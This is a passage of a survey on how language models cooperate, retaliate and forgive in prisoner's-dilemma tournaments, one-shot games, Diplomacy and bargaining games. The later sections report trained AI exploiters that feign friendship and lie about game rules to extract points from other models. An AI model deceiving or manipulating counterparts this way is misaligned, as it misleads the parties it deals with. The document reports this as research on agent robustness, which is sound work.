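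| Model | Defected against one-time defector | Defected against constant cooperator | Defected against constant defector | Model's points against constant defector | Constant defector's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 45 | 55 |
| Claude 2 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 10 | 90 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

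GPT-4 lost only the first round to the constant defector. The defector scored 25 points fewer than it would have by cooperating, so it had no incentive to exploit GPT-4.

Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 cooperated in every round with every opponent. Against the constant defector, each model scored zero, 80 points less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while the defector earned 20 points more. Either model could have guaranteed itself 50 points by always defecting. Their cooperation may have been a mechanical habit rather than generosity, since they made the same move against everyone. Akata and colleagues left several smaller models out of the main experiment because those models had a similar habit of picking whichever option came first in the prompt, which they did more than 95 percent of the time.

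The results for text-davinci-003 are the strangest. Against the one-time defector, it played like an ideal tit-for-tat player, retaliating once and then cooperating for the rest of the game. But it cooperated with the constant defector in six of the ten rounds, and it defected in nine of the ten against the program that had never defected. The constant defector earned 80 points, the same as it would have earned through mutual cooperation, while the model finished 60 points short of that. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero, so each result in effect describes a single ten-round game, which is thin evidence for calling a model forgiving or vindictive.

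Fontana and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B against an opponent that always defected. Llama 2 switched to consistent defection within about five to ten rounds and kept defecting as long as the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. When the prompt included the whole history, its cooperation soon began to rise again, and after round 50 it cooperated fully. Llama 3 kept defecting however much history the prompt included. GPT-3.5 moved towards defection much more slowly than the other two.

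Both studies used the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which never defected in ten rounds in one study but learned to defect within ten rounds in the other. Their disagreement therefore does not come only from the choice of models or opponents. The prompts, payoffs and temperature also differed.

An opponent could badly harm GPT-3.5, as it could Forgiver, without gaining enough to make the exploitation worthwhile. GPT-3.5 cooperates with hostile opponents 20 to 40 percent of the time. At the usual payoffs, that rate would give a constant defector 1.8 to 2.6 points a round and leave GPT-3.5 with 0.6 to 0.8.

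### Defection with no next round

In a repeated game, a player might cooperate after a defection to improve relations in later rounds. A one-shot game removes that motive. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o in a one-shot sequential prisoner's dilemma, where one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. They asked the model what it would do as first mover, as second mover after a cooperation, and as second mover after a defection. They ran each of six payoff sets fifty times and compared the answers with those of 112 people from an earlier experiment.

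A second mover who cooperates after the first mover defects gives up some of its own payoff to raise the defector's. In one of the six games, cooperating lowers the second mover's payoff from 15 to 10 and raises the first mover's from 15 to 90.

GPT-4o's willingness to cooperate after the other player defected depended almost entirely on the instructions. With the instructions that the human participants had read, it cooperated after a defection 95 percent of the time, averaged over the six games. With a machine-optimised rewording, which Lu and colleagues used for their main results, it did so 2 percent of the time. The human participants did so 6 percent of the time, so GPT-4o was either far more generous than people towards a defector or slightly less generous, depending on the prompt.

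Under the original instructions, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 percent of trials in each of the three positions, which probably reflects a failure to distinguish the questions more than kindness. Under the reworded instructions, it clearly distinguished them, cooperating in 98 percent of trials after a cooperation and in 2 percent after a defection. The rate after a defection was higher, at 34 percent, when GPT-4o was explicitly instructed to behave rationally, although a self-interested player would never cooperate in that position.

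Even with the better prompt, GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time as first mover, compared with 30 percent for people. This left it exposed, because a second mover who cares only about points will defect every time to get the temptation payoff. Cooperating first would have lost fewer points against the human participants, because some of them cooperated in return. At the rates Lu and colleagues report, it would have earned more than defecting first in four of the six games, though by less than a point in two of them. GPT-4o cooperated at nearly the same rate whether or not cooperating first would have earned more, whereas people cooperated more when cooperation was worth more.

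### Tournaments and sudden changes of strategy

Few real opponents are as simple as these. A tournament tests an agent against a mixture of strategies, some of which retaliate and some of which exploit. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven evolutionary tournaments. Most began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten textbook strategies and two language models. Every player met every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The number of copies of each strategy then changed in proportion to the square of its average score relative to the field's, so a strategy with two copies needed to score about 12 percent above average to gain a third copy. After five such phases, weak strategies could be extinct.

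Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximise their total score and stated the probability that the match would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 percent (δ = 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25). They also asked the models to give a written reason for each move and collected almost 32,000 reasons.

Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in conditions where this put them at a severe disadvantage. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated the OpenAI model and all but one of its other rivals. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving and would return to cooperation both after being exploited and after successfully defecting itself. It still outperformed the OpenAI model when they played each other.

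Persistent cooperation is a poor policy when matches are very short. In the tournament with δ = 0.25, well below the threshold of 1/2 for sustaining cooperation, a self-interested opponent gains by defecting immediately. Forgiveness is more useful in longer matches. Suspicious tit-for-tat, one of the ten textbook strategies, defects in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so an agent that keeps cooperating after the first defection gets cooperation from then on. A grim trigger player responds to that defection by defecting for the rest of the match, which leads to mutual defection.

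In one of the explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros quote, a Gemini model mistakes retaliation for hostility. After three rounds against generous tit-for-tat, the model noted that its opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, concluded that the opponent would probably defect again, and chose to defect. Generous tit-for-tat defects only in reply to a defection, so both of the opponent's defections must have been responses to Gemini's own, which its explanation left out. An agent that reads the record this way will prolong a conflict that it started.

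These tournaments are better evidence about particular models than about companies. They included only small, inexpensive models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Claude 3 Haiku, which appeared in only one tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the four main combinations of model generation and match length only once, so a different run might have produced different survivors. Survival against one set of opponents also doesn't measure how much the best possible opponent could extract from a strategy.

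In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round, and each pairing played twenty times. Singh and colleagues report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies, and that they moved towards cooperation with cooperative opponents and towards defection with hostile ones. The models took longer to win against adaptive strategies, which Singh and colleagues take as a hint that these opponents had found a pattern to exploit.

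Singh and colleagues also changed the opponent's strategy in the middle of a game. This is a useful test of exploitability because an opponent can build trust by cooperating and then take advantage of it by defecting. When a cooperative opponent switched to defection, the models' cooperation fell by about 20 percent and then gradually recovered. Singh and colleagues describe the recovery as a return to a balanced response, but if the opponent was still defecting, it gained more and more points as the models resumed cooperating.

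The numbers from these experiments are too unreliable to support any conclusion. Singh and colleagues do not name the models. Only ten people took part in the comparison with humans, and the paper contradicts itself about the outcome. According to the introduction, the models adapt to a switch more slowly than people, but in the results table the best model takes 3.7 rounds and people take 5.4. The text also reports that people cooperated more after the switch, but the table gives 62.3 percent for people and 66.8 percent for the model.

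The scores are also inconsistent with the rules of the game. Singh and colleagues used the usual payoffs, under which a player who cooperates in 81.4 percent of rounds can average at most 3.37 points, even if the opponent never defects. The table lists an average of 4.25 for a model with that cooperation rate.

### What newer models do

GPT-4, Llama 2, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 are now outdated, and there is much less evidence on their successors. That evidence suggests that some later models rarely cooperate with a defector. Lu and colleagues tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2025 that reason at length before answering, on their sequential game. Averaged over the six games, both models cooperated after a defection in roughly 0 percent of trials. They also cooperated in only about 1 percent after the first mover had cooperated, and in 1 or 2 percent when they moved first.

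These models received the same prompt as GPT-4o, which cooperated in 97 percent of its first moves, so the difference lies in the models. Lu and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may unintentionally lead a model towards self-interested play. A self-interested opponent cannot exploit such an agent, but the agent exploits anyone who trusts it, and two such agents never reach the payoff for mutual cooperation.

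A model is not harsh simply because it is newer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini played in the same tournaments under identical prompts, and Gemini retaliated and exploited while GPT-4o mini remained trusting. Within Meta's Llama family, the newer model may even be more forgiving. Llama 3 70B played like grim trigger in 2024, whereas Llama 3.3 70B resembled generous tit-for-tat in Pal and colleagues' 2026 study, though the two teams' different methods may explain part of the difference.

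Lu and colleagues' games also end after one exchange, so defecting in reply to a defection has no later consequences. These games cannot show whether o3-mini or o4-mini would keep defecting against a partner who defected once and then cooperated for the next nine rounds.

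## How instructions, game length and memory change the response

Adding one sentence to the prompt can make a forgiving model unforgiving. The broadest evidence comes from Pal and colleagues, who questioned five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B) and then changed one feature of the prompt at a time. The basic prompt used the usual payoffs and described the game's length only as "several rounds".

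### Five models, five strategies

The table shows how often each model cooperated in 50 trials of each situation. The last two columns, calculated from these counts, give the average points per round each side would earn if the model followed its inferred strategy in an endless game against an opponent that always defects.

| Model | First round | Both cooperated | The other exploited it | It exploited the other | Both defected | Defector earns | Model earns |
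|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | 2.18 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | 2.72 | 0.57 |

Claude's answers match Forgiver exactly, and GPT-4o's match grim trigger. Gemini's answers are a looser version of win-stay lose-shift. GPT-5's fall between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver, and Llama's are closest to generous tit-for-tat.

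Four of the five models always retaliated immediately, so these four differ only in what they do afterwards. If the opponent keeps defecting, Claude and GPT-5 try cooperating again every second round, while GPT-4o never does. Against a constant defector, GPT-5 would average half a point a round, while GPT-4o, the older of the two OpenAI models, would average a full point.

Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were equilibria in the endless game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's were at δ = 0.99. At that game length, a constant defector gains only about 0.01 points a round from exploiting Claude or GPT-5, so the difference matters little to an opponent.

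### When the game might end

Forgiveness is riskier for an agent when the game is likely to end sooner. Pal and colleagues added a sentence giving the probability that the interaction would end after each round, with values corresponding to δ = 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

Claude played Forgiver at every value of δ, including 0.5, where an opponent can gain 0.67 points a round by exploiting it. Llama changed its strategy whenever the prompt stated a stopping probability, but the size of that probability made little or no difference. It never cooperated after being exploited, and it played grim trigger or something very close to it at all four values. This protected Llama, because its original strategy forgave 26 percent of defections, above the safe limit of about 17 percent at δ = 0.8.

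GPT-5 adjusted in the right direction according to theory. After exploiting the other player, it cooperated in 43 trials at δ = 0.99 and 9 at δ = 0.5. After mutual defection, it cooperated in 50 and 32. But its strategy was not an equilibrium at any of the four values of δ. Gemini opened with cooperation less often as the expected game grew shorter, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper's table of raw counts gives 10 opening cooperations at δ = 0.5, while its table of estimated strategies implies 23. The two tables also give different results for GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection.

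In another test, Pal and colleagues told the models that there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5, which had always opened a repeated game by cooperating, defected in all 50 trials. Gemini cooperated in 8 trials and Llama in all 50, so an opponent who plays Llama only once can defect and collect the temptation payoff.

The models also played complete games against one another and against copies of themselves, one game per pairing. When the prompt announced "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When it announced exactly ten, only GPT-5 changed its play, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. This earned it 32 points against each of the other four models, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout, and left its opponent with 27. The other four could have done the same at no risk. No player defected before round ten, so these games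 don't test how a known ending affects forgiveness.

### Temptation, scale and language

Pal and colleagues also varied the temptation to defect. They used the games that pay each player 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 + x and the cooperator gets 0. As x rises, defecting gains more and retaliation has less effect, so a sensible agent should become less forgiving.

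Claude played Forgiver at every x from 0 to 9. A constant defector exploits Forgiver every second round, so it averages (10 + x + x)/2 = 5 + x points per round. At x = 9 the defector averages 14 points, 4 more than it would get from mutual cooperation, while Claude averages 4.5 and could have guaranteed itself 9 by always defecting. An opponent therefore gains a lot by exploiting Forgiver in this game, although it would gain almost nothing by doing so at the usual payoffs.

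Other models did adapt. GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection in 47 of 50 trials at x = 1 but in no more than 5 at any higher value. Gemini opened with cooperation in all 50 trials at x = 3 but in only 5 at x = 9. Llama responded erratically to being exploited, cooperating afterward in 43 trials at x = 1, 13 at x = 2, 30 at x = 3, 5 at x = 5 and 22 at x = 8. In a long game, one defection gains the opponent x points and retaliation takes away 10, so the highest safe rate of forgiveness is 1 − x/10. At x = 8 that limit is 20 percent, but Llama forgave 44 percent of defections. All of the million sampled opponents earned more against that strategy than a copy of the strategy did.

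Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the game strategically, so a player who cares only about points should play the same way. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether models do. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 each play ten-round games against a copy of itself. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimise: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, 10 for an exploited cooperator and 0 for the exploiter. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000 and wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 10,000 games.

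Scale alone substantially changed how often the models cooperated, but often in opposite directions for different models, so the average across the five models doesn't describe any one of them. The effect of scale also depended strongly on the language. Part of the language effect may come from a flaw in the Chinese and Arabic prompts, which list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues knew of this but kept the wording for consistency with an earlier test framework, so they treat the five languages as five different prompts rather than translations of one.

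Each agent also received a one-line persona, either cooperative or selfish. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona than under the cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona. In an interrogation, "cooperative" could mean willing to talk to the police, but that ambiguity is present at every scale and cannot by itself explain the reversal. The models' next moves generally depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, which is a weakness in an agent that needs to notice defections. Since the agents played only against copies of themselves, the experiment does not measure how much an exploiter could gain.

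### One-sentence instructions

Instructions had the largest and most predictable effects. Pal and colleagues repeated all the questions with one of nine sentences added to the basic prompt. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect after every outcome, although GPT-5 still opened with cooperation in 7 of 50 trials and Llama in 11. When told "Try to get more points than the other agent", the four models that had always retaliated now defected almost always, while Llama played something close to grim trigger.

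The cooperative instructions matter more for exploitability because they can stop a model from retaliating. The table gives the number of trials out of 50 in which each model cooperated immediately after being exploited.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
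| "Think about fair outcomes." | 0 | 48 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | 0 | 40 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | 50 | 2 | 50 | 30 | 4 |
| "Be a saint." | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

"Be a saint" unsurprisingly produced unconditional cooperation in every model but Llama, which played almost exactly like Forgiver. "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" is a bigger practical concern, since a company might reasonably give its agent a similar instruction. It forbids exploiting others but allows the agent to defend itself, yet Claude and GPT-4o cooperated in every trial after being exploited. Against either of them, a constant defector would earn 5 points a round and the model would earn none.

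When instructed to think about fair outcomes, Gemini cooperated with an exploiter almost every time, while Claude continued to retaliate. A developer who tested this instruction on one model would learn little about its effect on another.

Competitive instructions prevent exploitation, but two agents that follow them lose the large gains from mutual cooperation. In a tournament among the strategies of five models instructed to "Maximize your own number of points", Llama's grim trigger scored highest because it cooperated with its own copy and with GPT-5 and lost very little to the defectors.

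### Tournaments without a defector

Pal and colleagues ran tournaments between the inferred strategies for 15 of their experiments: the basic prompt, the instruction "Play like a pro", the four stopping probabilities and the nine values of x from 1 to 9. Claude's strategy, which was Forgiver in all but one experiment, won 12 of the 15 tournaments when strategies also played copies of themselves and 11 when they did not. It finished in the top three every time.

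The tournament included only the five models' strategies, and under the basic prompt most pairs cooperated throughout. The differences in score came from Gemini's occasional opening defections. Forgiver recovered quickly from these and averaged 2.98 points a round against Gemini, while GPT-4o's grim trigger averaged 2.85. GPT-5 won, beating Claude by 0.0001 points in a total of almost 15.

Adding one constant defector would have changed the result. At δ = 0.99, grim trigger would have scored 0.99 points a round against it and Forgiver 0.50. Adding these scores to the published totals puts GPT-4o first with 15.84, Claude on 15.48 and the defector last with about 13. Forgiver's victories therefore show that it is good at repairing cooperation among players who want to cooperate, but they are little evidence of how it copes with uncooperative ones.

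### How much history the prompt contains

One round of history does not show whether the other player's defection was unprovoked or retaliation for the agent's own earlier move. Pal and colleagues therefore repeated their questions with two rounds of history. In one situation, the model had exploited the other player two rounds earlier and been exploited in the latest round. Llama responded to this retaliation by cooperating in all 50 trials, and GPT-5 did so in 46. Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 trials and Gemini in 48, which would prolong a cycle of defection they had started.

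The extra round made Claude harsher towards persistent defectors. If the other player defected again while Claude was retaliating, Claude now defected once more before trying to cooperate. Against a player who always defects, this strategy cooperates every third round instead of every second, which lowers the defector's average score per round from 3 points to 2.33 and raises Claude's from 0.50 to 0.67.

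Llama became more forgiving. The paper's text gives two incompatible descriptions of its behaviour, first that it always defects after being exploited, and second that it cooperates unless exploited twice in a row. The data tables support the second. After being exploited, Llama cooperated in 38 of 50 trials if the round before the exploitation was mutual cooperation, in all 50 if it was mutual defection, and in none if Llama had been exploited in that round too. In a long game against a constant defector, Llama would eventually cooperate in two rounds out of three. The defector would then average 3.67 points per round, 0.67 more than from mutual cooperation, and Llama would average 0.33.

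Longer histories can reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in games of up to 500 rounds and told them that each round had a 99 percent chance of leading to another. They tested seven open-weight models on the prisoner's dilemma, the public-goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player names a claim and gains by slightly undercutting the other's. They also varied how many past rounds the models could see, from 0 to 80. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

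In the prisoner's dilemma, only two of the seven models cooperated less when shown more rounds of history. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92.1 percent of rounds when shown two rounds, 36.2 percent with five and 20.6 percent with eighty. Mistral-7B fell from 96.9 percent with two rounds to 85.3 percent with eighty. The other five cooperated almost without exception at every history length from one round upward. Declines were more common in the other games. Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation stayed steady in the prisoner's dilemma but dropped from 50.8 to 6.9 percent in the trust game.

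Liu and colleagues tested whether the length of the record or its content was reducing cooperation. In the trust game, they kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tried. Old defections in the record had therefore been discouraging cooperation, though the models may also have had difficulty with long prompts.

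The researchers also removed the instruction to reason before choosing. With 80 rounds of history in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round without written reasoning and in 6.9 percent of rounds with it. This is the largest of several effects the researchers selected by taking the most affected game for each model. GPT-OSS-20B still scored poorly in the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning. On a scale where mutual cooperation scores 200 and mutual defection 100, it averaged 117 without reasoning and 114 with it, given 80 rounds of history.

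The researchers searched the models' written reasoning and found that words about trust and joint benefit became rarer as the history grew, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. To test whether this mattered, they trained Mistral-7B further on public-goods reasoning that focused on long-term consequences. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate then rose from 85.3 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma and from 34.8 to 100 percent in the trust game. But 98 percent of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates would get the same scores against a copy of itself, so these results don't establish whether the trained model would still retaliate against an exploiter.

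One experiment, by Liu and colleagues, bears on exploitation. It paired an agent that saw two rounds of history with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the Llama 4 Scout agent with the shorter history cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner. Limiting the history made the agent more forgiving, but its partner did not reciprocate.

### What the model concludes about its opponent

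An agent's next move may depend on what kind of player it thinks its opponent is. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) examined this using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized model that writes long reasoning before it answers. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five strategies: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70 percent chance of another round.

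The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's type and one about its next move. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. The table compares these probabilities before any reasoning and after all of it.

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before | Identified correctly, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
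|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat, where it halved the probability that the model chose the best move. Cooperating is the best reply to tit-for-tat, while defecting is best against the constant cooperator, the constant defector and the random player. The model's general shift towards defection therefore did not hurt its play against those three, even when it had not identified its opponent.

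Against tit-for-tat, the model's own defections provoked retaliation, which led to many rounds of mutual defection. The model increasingly misidentified the opponent as a constant defector, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. In 94.6 percent of the rounds where it misidentified the opponent's strategy, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning.

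This inference was partly reasonable, because tit-for-tat and constant defection look the same in the visible record after ten rounds of mutual defection. The model's mistake was to become nearly certain on ambiguous evidence when it could have tested the opponent by cooperating for two rounds. Against a constant defector, this test loses 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 points in expectation. Against tit-for-tat, it loses 1 point immediately but then restores mutual cooperation, which adds 2 points in every later round, or 2 × 0.7/0.3 = 4.67 points in expectation. If those are the only two possibilities, the test raises the expected score whenever the probability of tit-for-tat is above about one third.

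The model's answer about its opponent tended to change before its intended move did. Tirapongprasert and colleagues take this as evidence that beliefs guide decisions, though they describe beliefs as one influence among others. They also decoded words from the model's internal activations and found terms related to exploitation in many rounds where the model never mentioned it in its written reasoning. Since they did not alter those activations, the experiment does not show whether what they decoded affected the model's choice.

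### Why studies of defection disagree

Several explanations for how models respond to defection have direct support from experiments that changed one factor and kept the rest fixed. Fontana's team gave Llama 2 and Llama 3 the same prompt and opponents, and only Llama 2 was tolerant. In Lu's experiment, rewriting the prompt reduced GPT-4o's cooperation after a defection from 95 to 2 percent. GPT-4 also began forgiving when Akata's team told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Llama 2 cooperated more with a constant defector when it could see a longer history, whereas Liu and colleagues found that longer histories made models less cooperative when they played their own copies.

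Different prompts may explain why Meta's Llama 3.3 appears to play more leniently than Llama 3. Llama 3 played like grim trigger when Fontana's team told it to get as many points as possible, and Llama 3.3 did the same when Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its own points. This is an inference, since neither team tested both models with the same prompt.

A similar inference may explain why GPT-5 cooperated readily but o3-mini and o4-mini, in Lu's experiment, almost always defected. Those smaller reasoning models played one-shot games. GPT-5 also defected in all 50 trials when told there would be no further interaction, so o3-mini and o4-mini might cooperate if they expected another round. The number of rounds cannot explain the difference in GPT-4o's results. It never cooperated in the one-shot game of Pal and colleagues but did so 97 percent of the time when it moved first in Lu's.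 Those experiments differed in wording, payoffs and whether the players moved at the same time, and no one has separated the effects of the three.

GPT-4's continued defection after the other player defects once is the hardest result to explain. Akata's team told it that the game would last exactly ten rounds, which might discourage an agent from repairing cooperation. Pal and colleagues also ran ten-round games, but these included no early defection that could test this explanation. GPT-4 might also have mistaken a single defection for a fixed habit, as the DeepSeek model did with tit-for-tat. However, it kept defecting even when the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect only once, so this mistake is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

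## Opponents that deceive or are trained to exploit

A determined opponent may feign friendship, lie about the rules and search for an agent's weak points. A program that defects in every round does none of these, so tests against fixed opponents can understate how much a determined opponent can take from the agent. Some researchers have therefore built opponents that wait for a good moment to attack, or trained opponents against the agent they are meant to exploit. Others have let ordinary models make promises to each other and counted how many the models broke.

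### An early exploiter

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. Only one can win, so alliances rarely last. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring to make peace worthwhile. Each year, a player earns welfare points equal to the number of supply centres it holds minus the number of military units it keeps. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible before the game ends after a fixed number of years. A country with six centres and six units earns nothing that year. If it kept only one unit, it would earn five points, but a neighbour that kept its army could easily invade.

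Mukobi's team proved that mutual disarmament can still be an equilibrium on a simplified map with at least six players, if the other players respond to any attack by seizing the attacker's centres. Everyone earns more by disarming earlier, but doing so also makes them depend more on that joint response.

The researchers had language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play all seven countries, usually for ten years. They then gave an exploiter control of one or two countries. Prompting a language model to exploit the others worked poorly, so the exploiter combined a normal GPT-4 agent with a program that had learned ordinary Diplomacy by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that raises the reward. The exploiter started with GPT-4. Once the other players were down to ten units, or after three years, it switched to the trained program and attacked. When it held more than ten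 centres, or two years remained, it switched back to GPT-4 to disarm and collect points.

Mukobi and colleagues scored exploitability as

E = max over coalitions C of [min over members i of C of (uᵢ when exploiting − uᵢ when playing normally)],

where uᵢ is player i's welfare points per year. For each coalition of exploiters, the score takes the member who gained least, and then picks the coalition for which that gain was largest. With a single exploiter, this is its gain over ordinary play, which may fall short of full cooperation.

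One exploiter was enough to profit, while two conquered more of the map but scored lower because they had to share it. The score could be too low, since a better exploiter might have gained more. It could also be too high, because the team ran only one game for each set of exploiters, and picking the largest of several noisy results tends to overstate the gain. The published error bars omit the variation in those single games.

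The written record shows that the attacks worked because the agents left centres undefended, kept disarming beside openly aggressive neighbours and failed to organise a joint defence. Mukobi and colleagues call them "extremely dovish and credulous" because they kept believing the exploiters had peaceful motives long after the attacks had begun. In Akata's ten-round games that same year, GPT-4 had refused to forgive even one defection, but that harshness did not predict how it would treat an aggressor that sent friendly messages.

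### Training an opponent against a fixed model

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained an opponent directly against the model they wanted to exploit. They designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, then both simultaneously propose how many coins to keep. If the proposals total more than ten, the game scales them down, so two players who both ask for ten get five each. The game then reveals both hands and both proposals, so players can use the next round to punish a lie or a greedy proposal.

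The best joint strategy is to tell the truth and give all ten coins to the player with the winning hand. That player gets 100 points and the other gets none, but each holds the winning hand half the time. The table gives average points per round, calculated from the rules.

| How they play | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and give the coins to the winning hand | 50 | 50 |
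| Both always ask for all ten coins | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| The first always asks for ten, the second cooperates | 52.5 | 25 |
| The first gets every coin in every round | 55 | 0 |

An exploiter gains at most 5 points a round over mutual cooperation, while its victim can lose all 50. There is a similar imbalance between Forgiver and a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma.

The exploiter was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Its opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. Only Qwen learned during training. It played badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS, and the gap between their scores widened from there. These results are averaged over three runs with different random seeds.

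Qwen achieved this partly by lying about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepted the claim. Piche and colleagues observed that in one such exchange, GPT-OSS spent its reasoning on arithmetic and did not consider deception. Knowing the rules of rock-paper-scissors would have been enough to catch the lie.

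The team found a similar pattern against GPT-5 nano, a small version of GPT-5, also at low reasoning effort. Exploitation began after about 150 training steps, and the exploiter again misstated which hand won. Because access to the model was limited, the team could do only one training run. Results of this kind of training can vary greatly with the random seed, so the run shows that GPT-5 nano can be exploited but provides little evidence of how reliably.

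Each run took about 56 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, and the GPT-5 nano run also cost roughly 300 dollars in access fees. A business that bargains with the same agent many times could easily afford this. Neither target has been tested with longer reasoning, which might have helped it resist.

### Why self-interested training produces greedy agents

Qwen learned to lie without being told to, because lying earned points. Piche's team also trained models against copies of themselves, rewarding each copy only for its own points. Groups of games share the same random events, such as the hands dealt, and training reinforces the moves that led to better scores than the rest of the group got.

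They applied it to small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and the moves labelled A and B. In the second, Split No-Comm, the players divided hats, books and balls without exchanging messages, and each side's values were public. The third was Trust-and-Split. In every game, all the models ended with the payoffs of greedy play.

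The loss of existing cooperation is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, where every model's payoff started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before their scores collapsed, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and became greedy without a cooperative phase.

Ordinary training of this sort treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. If the other copy does not yet retaliate, defecting raises the model's score, so the model learns to defect. The copy learns to defect too, and soon neither cooperates. Both would have done better if one had learned to retaliate early enough to stop defection from raising the other's score.

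In Trust-and-Split, the agents trained against their own copies reported their hands honestly and then asked for all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partner asked for ten coins regardless of what they said. The agent trained against GPT-OSS benefited from deception because GPT-OSS would concede.

Rewarding each copy for the two players' combined points has the opposite effect. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points a round with one another, almost the maximum. Against agents trained for self-interest, they earned only 17.5 points while the greedy agents earned 50.6. Compared with two cooperators playing together, the greedy agents gained less than a point and the cooperators lost more than 32. The cooperators also earned less than the 25 points an honest cooperator should get against a greedy player, so they probably asked for too few coins in some rounds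 when they held the winning hand.

### Steering an opponent that is still learning

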